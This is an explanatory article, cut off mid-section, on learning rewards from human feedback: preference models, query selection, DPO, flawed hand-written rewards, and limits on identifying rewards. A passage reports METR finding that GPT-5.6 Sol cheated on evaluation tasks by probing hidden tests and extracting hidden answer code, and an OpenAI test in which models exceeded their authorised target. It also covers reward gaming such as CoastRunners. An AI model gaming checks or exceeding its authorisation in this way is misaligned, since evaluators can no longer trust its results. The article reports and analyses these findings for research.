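# Reward learning from human feedback: weak theoretical foundations, sensitivity to queries, and feedback loops

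## How a reward is learned from human answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. Developers fit a numerical score to those judgements and then train the system to earn a high score. The method works well enough to have become a routine stage in making chatbots, but it has few guarantees, and what it learns can depend on which questions people happened to answer.

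Reinforcement learning generally starts from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each behaviour or outcome. A program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high total. Someone has to write the rule, but nobody knows quite how to write one for a household robot or a helpful conversation, and hand-written rules have often rewarded the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern alternative to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring the goal from people's comparisons between behaviours.

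In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described the approach as using human feedback to determine what to achieve and reinforcement learning to find out how. They were hopeful about it but warned that the trained system's behaviour depends on the learned reward in a way that is "potentially very fragile", because a reward that captures most of a goal, but not all of it, can lead training to a degenerate solution.

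### A robot and two clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips. The robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg in a physics simulator. It is unclear how to write "backflip" as a formula over its positions and velocities, but people can recognize one. So the researchers watched pairs of video clips of Hopper, lasting one to two seconds each, and picked the better clip. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour of human time, Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again.

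This example illustrates most of the field's terms. The policy is the robot's way of acting, here a neural network that turns what the robot senses into joint movements. A query is one question of the form "which of these two clips is better?", and the rater is the person who answers. The reward model is a second neural network that assigns a number to each moment of the robot's behaviour, and a clip's reward is the sum of those numbers. The reward function that the rater has in mind is not stored in the computer, so training can at most find numbers that would account for the rater's answers.

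Raters had four options: left clip, right clip, tie, or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded "can't tell" answers. For Hopper's ordinary task, hopping forwards, they hired contractors, who typically took three to five seconds per query. Their written instructions said that the robot's centre should move to the right and that, if two clips were about equal on this, the one with the higher centre should win. The instructions therefore described much of the reward before anyone had watched a clip, and the raters' job was to apply them.

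### From choices to a score

An answer tells the program which clip is better and leaves open by how much. To get from answers to numbers, the method needs an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x) for the reward of clip x. The Bradley–Terry model is then

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

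The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two clips have the same reward, the gap is 0 and the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every clip changes no predicted answer, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The formula also treats strength of preference and consistency of answers as the same thing. If every rater agrees that one flip is very slightly cleaner than another, the formula implies an enormous gap in reward. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in his online textbook, the RLHF Book, describes the model as a useful approximation that often works well. That seems about right in practice, but the model still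 rests on an assumption about people that they can violate.

Fitting the reward model means choosing the network's weights so that the recorded answers come out as probable as possible. In practice the program minimises a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss. For one answer it is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred clip) − r(rejected clip)),

and the program averages this over all the answers in the data. Suppose the reward model puts the preferred clip 1 point ahead. The loss is then 0.31. With the two clips level it is 0.69, and with the preferred clip 1 point behind it is 1.31. The program nudges the weights to bring the average down, and the push from each answer is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the opposite answer: 27% in the first of these cases, 73% in the last. Answers that surprise the model move it a lot, and answers that it already predicts with confidence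 hardly move it.

If 73 out of 100 raters prefer clip x to clip y, the loss for that pair is lowest when the gap between the two clips' rewards is about 1. If all 100 prefer x, no finite gap is best, and fitting would push the two rewards apart indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights, which limits such gaps. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. This assumption keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, which limits how much a careless answer can distort the fit.

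The fact that matters most for the charge of brittleness is that the loss averages only over pairs that somebody compared, counting a pair ten times if it appears ten times. The reward model still outputs numbers for the clips in a pair that nobody compared, but it extrapolates them from other clips. Leike and colleagues state that a large enough model can still learn the correct reward in the limit of infinite data "from the right distribution", which makes the claim depend as much on the distribution as on the amount of data.

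### The loop

Training Hopper did not consist of collecting 900 answers and then switching on the reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues ran a cycle:

1. The policy moves the robot, and the program records the result.
2. The program cuts clips from the recordings and selects pairs of them.
3. A rater compares the two clips in each pair.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
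5. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, which changes how the robot moves, and the recordings change with it.

These steps run at the same time, so the policy keeps training while the rater answers. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came at the start, from a policy with random weights, when the clips showed little more than flailing. The researchers then gradually reduced the query rate, to half its initial value by two million time steps, but never stopped asking. They wanted a decent reward model early and enough later answers to update it as the robot began doing new things.

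Two steps in this cycle determine which queries people are asked. The first is forming the candidate pool, the set of clip pairs that could become queries. The clips show the robot's own recent behaviour, so the policy determines what the pool contains. If a Hopper never leaves the ground, the pool has no clip of a flip, and no method of selecting queries can produce one about flips.

The other is the query selection rule, which picks queries from the pool. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs for every one they showed to a rater. They fitted three reward models, each to its own random resample of the answers, and trained the policy on the average of the three. Each model predicted the rater's choice for every candidate pair, and the pairs with the most divergent predictions went to the rater. For example, a pair for which the models put the left clip's chance of winning at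 90%, 50% and 20% would be chosen over one for which all three put it at 70%. The researchers took disagreement as a sign that the answers so far had not settled which clip was better. They call the method a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and in some of their tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

The reward models shape the policy, the policy produces the pool of clips, raters judge the clips on which the reward models disagree, and their answers are used to refit the reward models. This feedback loop could, in theory, help or hurt. Suppose the policy finds a motion that earns a high score but looks nothing like a flip. The motion will soon appear often in the recordings, a rater will see it and mark it down, and the next refit will correct the score. Leike and colleagues favour continuing feedback for this reason. But an early mistake in the reward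 model could also steer the policy away from some good behaviour. Clips of that behaviour would then vanish from the pool, so raters would never give the answers needed to correct the mistake.

### Language models

The same method applies to chatbots with few changes. The policy is a language model, a prompt replaces the robot's situation, and two responses to the prompt replace the two clips. A rater reads both responses and chooses one. The formula and the loss stay the same, except that the reward model assigns a single number to a whole response, given its prompt.

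Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for later work with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked model responses to some 33,000 prompts. To save time, they ranked four to nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The data were noisy, with two raters agreeing on a comparison about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other raters with 70%. A reward model therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have.

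One addition matters for later arguments. When the language model trains on the reward model, it pays a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The program maximises the average of

r(prompt, response) − β log(π(response) / π_ref(response)),

where π is the probability that the policy now gives to the response, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model usually produced the responses that raters compared, so the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model has answers to go on.

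*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the human choices, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The objective above can be solved algebraically for the best policy. Rearranging the solution expresses the reward of a response as β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π / π_ref). The trained policy still defines an implicit reward, which depends on the queries just as an explicit one does.

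These methods are no longer the only training a language model receives after its initial training on text. In the 2026 text of the RLHF Book, Lambert lists two other kinds, imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the result. He still regards RLHF and its relatives as a core stage.

### Where the queries come from

In the simplest arrangement, the queries come from a fixed dataset collected before training. The original form of DPO works this way, and Rafailov and colleagues note that practitioners would like to reuse public datasets rather than gather their own. Reusing a dataset is cheaper, but its responses may come from another model, and the new policy's responses can become less like them during training.

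Developers can instead sample new answers from the current policy and ask raters to compare them. Ouyang and colleagues describe how this could be repeated continuously, though most of their own comparisons came from earlier models trained only by imitation. According to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book, a typical contract for human comparisons runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and people use "on-policy" loosely to mean data from the current family of models. Lambert reports a common belief that such data are necessary, but adds that the necessity "is not well documented".

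Active selection chooses among queries by a rule, such as how much three reward models disagree. It can be combined with either of the other arrangements, since the pool can be an old dataset or, as with Hopper, the policy's latest behaviour. Fresh sampling and active selection are both adaptive querying, in which the next queries depend on earlier answers, the current reward model or the current policy. With a fixed dataset, the reward model can be wrong because the right queries are missing, but it cannot influence which queries raters get.

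### What could settle the matter

Researchers have studied reward learning through theorems, simulations, studies with people and records of deployed systems, each of which can settle only some of the questions. A theorem holds for every case that meets its assumptions. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, can claim that DPO inherits a consistency property from the Bradley–Terry model, meaning that enough data would lead to the right answer, provided that the data satisfy suitable conditions. A proof cannot establish whether real raters and datasets satisfy those conditions. Similarly, a theorem that demonstrates a failure shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs.

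In a simulation, the researcher writes the true reward and a program, called a simulated rater, answers in place of a person. The researcher can then measure the error in the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues checked their learned rewards this way on standard robotics tasks, and training with 700 simulated answers came close to matching ordinary training on the true reward. But their simulated rater always picked the clip with more true reward, whereas a person can get tired or misread a clip. On most of these tasks, answers from human contractors were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones.

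Studies with people are the only way to find out how people answer, but they can lack an independent measure of success. The backflip task, for example, has no known true reward, so the only way to test whether training worked is to have people judge the result again. Deployed systems have real users and operate at scale, but their makers change many things between versions, and outsiders see little of the data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and a description of how it was collected.

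## What goes wrong when rewards are written by hand

People turned to learned rewards because anyone writing a reward by hand has to anticipate everything a program might do to earn points, including things nobody has seen it do yet. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that people struggle to give behaviours consistent numerical scores but can sometimes easily judge which of two is better.

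### The CoastRunners case

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained a program to maximise these points, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the result. The program found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

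The learning algorithm worked correctly. Clark and Amodei report that circling earned more than anyone could earn by completing the course in the normal way, so a better algorithm would not have corrected the behavior. DeepMind (2020) later described the case as an error of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate steps so that a program learns faster. But in OpenAI's own account, nobody added rewards. The targets were the game's existing scoring system, and the mistake was to assume that the score measured racing. A designer who avoids shaping could make the same mistake.

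A case like this proves that the failure can happen. It can also show the cause, since anyone can compare the points for circling with the points for finishing. It doesn't show how often written rewards fail, because racing games whose scores worked as intended are less likely to be written about, and Clark and Amodei give no count of them. They suggested that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have stopped the circling, which is plausible, but they report no run in which anyone tried it. The following year, Amodei was one of the researchers who taught Hopper to flip.

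### Published rewards for driving

Knox and colleagues came closer to measuring how common such faults are. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including all they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its problem, so they wrote to the researchers behind the other nine.

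One test by Knox and colleagues requires no training. It compares the total reward for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with the total for leaving the car parked. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten rewards. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total, presumably because the points for progress outweighed the penalty for the collision.

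The other two failed a stricter test, which measures how much risk of crashing a reward accepts. In a toy example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a successful drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If p is the share of drives that succeed, driving and parking come out level when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one drive in seven is better than a car that stays parked. If the crashes come halfway, the break-even point for trips of 10 kilometres is one crash every 55 kilometres. Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for the nine published rewards. None of them required safer driving than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by the researchers' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as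 many crashes as that.

These data are better than a collection of anecdotes, since the researchers did not pick papers for their faults. But they describe one field at one time, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which should not be judged by real road safety. Designers also have a reason to penalize collisions lightly during training. With a heavy penalty, a program that still drives badly may correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a more competent policy, or raise the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

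A reward function that ranks crashing above staying parked also does not necessarily produce a car that crashes on purpose. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, perhaps because designers had adjusted their rewards to remove such behaviour. All eight teams that explained their process had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory.

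Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, rewarding such things as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These rules of thumb for good driving have obvious exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes and leaving the method to the program. They offer eight checks for finding faults, but these take judgement to apply. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and calls some of the eight checks impractical to do by hand.

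### How specialists write rewards

Designing rewards by trial and error is normal outside driving too. In 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reported that 92% of 24 specialists had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people spend an hour on a small problem called Hungry Thirsty. These participants, mostly graduate students, had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning.

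The program moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The obvious choice is 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Although this reward matches the goal exactly and every available learning algorithm could learn from it, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards.

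More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the best policy for the reward was not the best policy for the goal. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were right, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave that a reward of 1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, thirsty but not hungry −0.35, and both −1. The program maximises the sum of rewards over time, so its best policy under this seemingly sensible ranking is to keep drinking and never eat. Staying at the water and drinking earns 0.3 on almost every step, while a program that sets off for food may become thirsty far from the water and get −1 on each step back. Most participants (83%) likewise weighed up situations one by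 one, and only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can be overfit to a learning algorithm, meaning that it works well with that algorithm but badly with another. They trained the same simple algorithm on 5,196 different rewards and changed only the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count. The rankings of the rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In a smaller comparison between algorithms, one algorithm trained on a given reward achieved 232,055 steps without hunger during training, while another trained on the same reward achieved 107.

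Booth and colleagues counted a participant as having overfit if a reward they had tried and dropped did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants overfit. The criterion is rather easy to meet, since participants tried about four rewards each and a large gap in any one of several comparisons was enough. The 53% figure is more reliable because the researchers could check each reward against a known correct answer, but it comes from a single toy problem and an hour's work.

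### Checking a reward against human rankings

A designer might catch such mistakes by asking someone to rank a few behaviours and seeing whether the reward puts them in the same order. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this into a score. Return to the toy driving reward and add a gamble, a way of driving that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which places it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. Four options make six pairs, and the person and the reward agree on all but that one. When there are no ties, the coefficient is

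(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means the reverse order. When there are ties, the denominator becomes √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where P counts agreements, Q counts disagreements, X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking.

The calculation needs neither a trained policy nor a known true reward. However, it counts every pair equally, so 0.67 doesn't show that the one disagreement is about crashing. The result also depends on which behaviours the person ranks. Muslimani and colleagues warn that behaviours drawn from one part of a task can miss errors elsewhere, and they recommend a varied sample. Checking a written reward therefore depends on the choice of queries, just as learning one does.

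In their 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. They picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time without help, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's true measure of success, so the participants had unusually good information.

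*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated craft that has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change of weights, and five saw only the total reward for each clip. Policies trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group's. The difference only just passed a one-sided significance test, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. Tuning was also hard work even with the coefficient, as participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

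The researchers then learned the eight weights from the 148 choices. The usual cross-entropy loss gave a success rate of 50% and a loss based on the coefficient gave 70%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lunar Lander's default reward, which is hand-written, reached 100%. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, learning one weight with the coefficient-based loss gave an average lap of 270.7 seconds, faster than the 276.0 seconds with the default reward. The cross-entropy loss was slightly worse than the default, at 277.7 seconds. No human judged those laps; the researchers labelled the faster lap in each pair as the better one. These results suggest that a learned reward can improve on a hand-written one, but that this is hard when the hand-written reward is already well designed.

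### Goals that do not fit the form

Better checking cannot help if no suitable reward exists. The standard form is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and in some versions on the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that for some tasks no suitable Markov reward exists.

One of their simplest examples has two states and two actions. Picture the states as rooms A and B, which a robot visits in turn, and the actions as a red and a blue button. The task is to press red in one room and blue in the other, and either way round will do. Write r(A, red) for the reward for pressing red in room A, and so on. In each round of the two rooms, the acceptable policies earn

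r(A, red) + r(B, blue) and r(A, blue) + r(B, red),

while the unacceptable ones, which press the same colour in both rooms, earn

r(A, red) + r(B, red) and r(A, blue) + r(B, blue).

The two acceptable totals add up to the sum of all four rewards, and so do the two unacceptable totals. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer chooses.

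The difficulty disappears if the state includes a record of the last button pressed, because the designer can then reward a change of colour. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, for a task in any finite environment, finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They drew tasks at random in environments with a handful of states, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward could express some of the tasks. These tasks were random sets of policies, which may not much resemble the goals people have, so we can't tell from this how often the limit matters in practice. Learning the reward does not remove the limit either. Hopper's reward model scored one moment at a time, whereas a chatbot's reward model scores a whole response and can take account of how its parts fit together.

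*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a more general warning about using a stand-in for the true reward. It calls the two rewards "unhackable" if a policy change that raises the stand-in can never lower the true reward. When every possible randomised policy is allowed, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Useful unhackable pairs can exist when only a finite set of policies is allowed. The theorem applies equally to learned rewards, but it doesn't establish how much true reward would be lost.

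### When a program can check the result

Written rewards have worked well in mathematics and programming. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against tests, and give a reward only for success. Lambert lists this training on checkable tasks alongside RLHF, and it follows the advice to reward outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement from September 2026 claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, along with leading results in software engineering. OpenAI attributes the model to years of work on several kinds of training, so we cannot tell from these scores how much the checkable rewards contributed.

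Even in programming, a model can pass a check without solving the task. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

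When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these a robust measurement and believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat. The evaluation shows how much a score can depend on whether evaluators notice cheating, but it tested a finished model, so it cannot establish that checkable rewards taught the model to cheat.

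Newer evidence is mixed. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0%, but this is the company's own test, and it measures a different behaviour from cheating on code. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

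A handwritten reward is most likely to be adequate when people want an outcome that a program can measure directly, such as a correct numerical answer rather than a backflip. It helps if there is little to trade off. A driving reward has to weigh progress against safety, comfort, the law and the interests of people outside the car, and many of the published rewards got those weights wrong. The program being trained must also succeed often enough to learn without shaping, as it could in Hungry Thirsty. The designer needs to test the reward in awkward cases as well as easy ones, since many of the faulty Hungry Thirsty rewards passed when food and water were close together.

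Finally, fooling the check has to be harder than solving the task. This depends as much on the system as on the reward formula. For example, a hidden answer is a good check only while the model cannot find the answer. Learned rewards have a similar problem, because training hard against a reward model can raise its score while true quality falls.

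## What human answers can and cannot reveal about a reward

In 2025 Joar Skalse, then finishing an Oxford doctorate on the theory of reward learning, asked whether RLHF would be guaranteed to find a good reward function if it ran forever. If raters could answer every query any number of times, the reward model would never lack data, so any remaining fault in the learned reward would come from the method itself.

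Skalse also wants a theory to establish whether reward functions are the right way to express goals, how much goes wrong when a system maximises a slightly mistaken reward, and how far false assumptions about people distort what a system learns from them. Even the distance between two rewards is hard to measure, because rewards that assign very different numbers can rank all policies the same way, and rewards with nearly equal numbers can rank them in opposite orders.

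Skalse thought he had made substantial progress on most of these questions and that complete answers to most or all of them were within reach. He guessed that a mathematical theory of how to specify goals for AI systems might take one to three years with a bit more attention from the field. He was judging his own research programme, and the results so far are less tidy than his assessment suggests, but some of the questions have exact answers.

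### Rewards that fit the same answers

A reward is partially identifiable when several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions cannot be told apart using different kinds of data. They treat a kind of data as a function f that turns the true reward into observations. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of such data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. This ambiguity does no harm if a policy that is best for one reward is also best for the other.

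Consider a robot that delivers parcels, and two candidate rewards for what it does.

| Outcome | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel arrives on time | 2 | 2 |
| Parcel arrives late | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Parcel never arrives | 0 | 0 |

Raters who never make mistakes will prefer on-time delivery to late delivery, and late delivery to none, whichever reward they have in mind. Suppose the robot can take two routes. The main road always gets the parcel there late. The shortcut gets it there on time half the time, but otherwise the robot gets stuck and delivers nothing, so the shortcut is worth 1 on average under either reward. The main road is better under reward A, where it is worth 1.2, and worse under reward B, where it is worth 0.8. Even perfect answers to every query about these outcomes would not show which route is better.

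If raters sometimes make mistakes, their answers can distinguish reward A from reward B. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model will pick the on-time delivery over the late one 69% of the time under reward A, where the gap is 0.8, and 77% of the time under reward B, where it is 1.2. With enough answers, researchers could tell these rates apart.

Skalse and colleagues prove this for clips of any length. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur in the environment. If raters never err, multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes their answers. In some environments, their answers also stay the same when rewards are rescaled by different amounts, as in the table, as long as the rewards keep their order and zero stays zero.

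The extra information comes entirely from the assumed pattern of errors. Raters have to judge each pair many times, and the percentages have to depend only on the gap in reward. If lateness is easy to spot in the clips, raters with reward A in mind might pick the on-time delivery 77% of the time, which would move the fitted reward towards B.

The theorem also relies on comparisons between clips of different lengths, including an empty clip. If all clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes no answer. This can matter a lot when the robot has some control over how long a task lasts, because a bonus for every step gives it a reason to take longer. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of such limits on clip length to future work.

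Comparisons of complete runs from the starting point determine a little less than comparisons of clips. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ into

R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This change is called potential shaping. Roughly speaking, the robot receives a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are

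(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). If Φ is the same for all starting states, the total for every run and every policy shifts by the same amount. This ambiguity is then harmless, because it doesn't change how runs or policies compare.

### When the environment changes

In an environment that stays the same, Bradley–Terry comparisons contain enough information to find a best policy. So do demonstrations of a person performing the task. Inferring a reward that would explain the person's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and much of the theory concerns it rather than comparisons.

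Suppose a garden with a locked gate lies between the delivery robot and its customer. No clip can show the robot crossing the garden, so no rater ever judges it. Two versions of reward A could agree on everything in the table but differ on an on-time delivery that tramples the garden, with the first giving −5 and the second giving 3. Both versions predict the same percentage for every pair of clips that can occur, and the main road is the best route under both. If someone then leaves the gate open, the best route under the first version is still the main road, for a reward of 1.2, but under the second it is through the garden, for a reward of 3.

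More answers from the world with the locked gate would not have helped. The way the neural network extrapolates determines which version the reward model resembles, and a network trained only on comparisons that on-time deliveries won may well favour the garden.

A further weakness of demonstrations is that a person's choice of route reflects only the route's average value. The shortcut succeeds half the time, so it averages 1 whether success is worth 2 and failure 0, or success is worth 0 and failure 2. An observer could not tell from the person's behaviour which reward is correct. If repairs raise the shortcut's success rate to 90%, the averages become 1.8 and 0.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds of the outcomes change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give an action any average value in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on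 an action's outcome as well as on the action.

A rater who compares a successful delivery with a failed one removes this ambiguity. Comparisons therefore carry over better than demonstrations when the probabilities of outcomes change, as long as the outcomes themselves are not new. For new outcomes, the researchers suggest collecting data in several environments. They also prove that combining two kinds of data helps whenever each rules out some rewards that the other allows. Within a single environment, however, most kinds of data seem to share the same ambiguities.

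### Preferences and mistakes

The delivery example took the raters' pattern of errors as known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a program cannot learn both this pattern and the reward from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, meaning whatever turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. They then imagine an observer who already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and so has nothing more to learn by watching.

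Many pairs of reward and planner still fit the observed behaviour. The person may want to do exactly what they do and be good at it, want the exact opposite and get everything wrong, or want nothing and act from habit. Every possible reward fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same behaviour.

Comparisons have the same problem. In the Bradley–Terry formula, replace r with −r, and suppose that the rater tends to pick the worse option. The probability of preferring x to y becomes

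σ(−[(−r(x)) − (−r(y))]) = σ(r(x) − r(y)),

which is the original probability, whatever the pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these implausible ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Reversing both takes only a few extra characters, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation from habit is simpler still, because it only describes the behaviour, while a realistic account also has to separate what the person wants from the person's mistakes. These arguments are partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the right answer is shortest.

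Whatever policy a system follows, there is some reward under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half of the worst possible shortfall. Unlike the ambiguity about the garden, this one may remain even after researchers observe the person in more environments.

Behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes. Separating them also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people want or how they err that observation cannot supply. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. One such assumption in the Bradley–Terry model is that, in any comparison, people choose the better option more than half of the time. This assumption is hard to object to when someone has agreed to pick the better of two backflips.

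Milder cases cause the practical problems. Suppose that raters usually choose the more confident of two chatbot answers. They may value confidence, or they may mistake it for accuracy, and their choices alone fit both explanations. The Bradley–Terry model assigns confidence a reward either way. Researchers could tell the raters which answer is correct and ask again, but treating the second choice as the real preference is another normative assumption, though a very reasonable one.

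The conclusions a program can draw from someone's choices depend on what it assumes about that person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that watches someone who does not yet know what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. One assumption is that the viewer's average regret, the enjoyment lost per film compared with always watching the best genre, shrinks towards zero. The program can then do well simply by predicting at each step that the viewer likes whatever they chose last time. But it cannot reliably learn how much they like the other genres, because for any method of inferring the full reward, there is a viewer for whom the error never shrinks to zero.

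The program can learn the full reward, up to a constant, under a stronger assumption. The viewer's estimates of their own enjoyment must converge on the truth, and the viewer must choose each genre with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated reward. The program can then infer the rewards from how often the viewer chooses each genre. Some guarantees for such viewers are still conjectures, including one about matching their choice probabilities.

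### When the model of the person is wrong

No assumption about people will be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and examines which errors each model can tolerate. If a small error in the model could ruin the learned reward, improving the model would be of little use.

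*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer for demonstrations. In its set-up, a list of numbers θ determines the reward, and the learner picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable under its assumed model of the person. The error in that model is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

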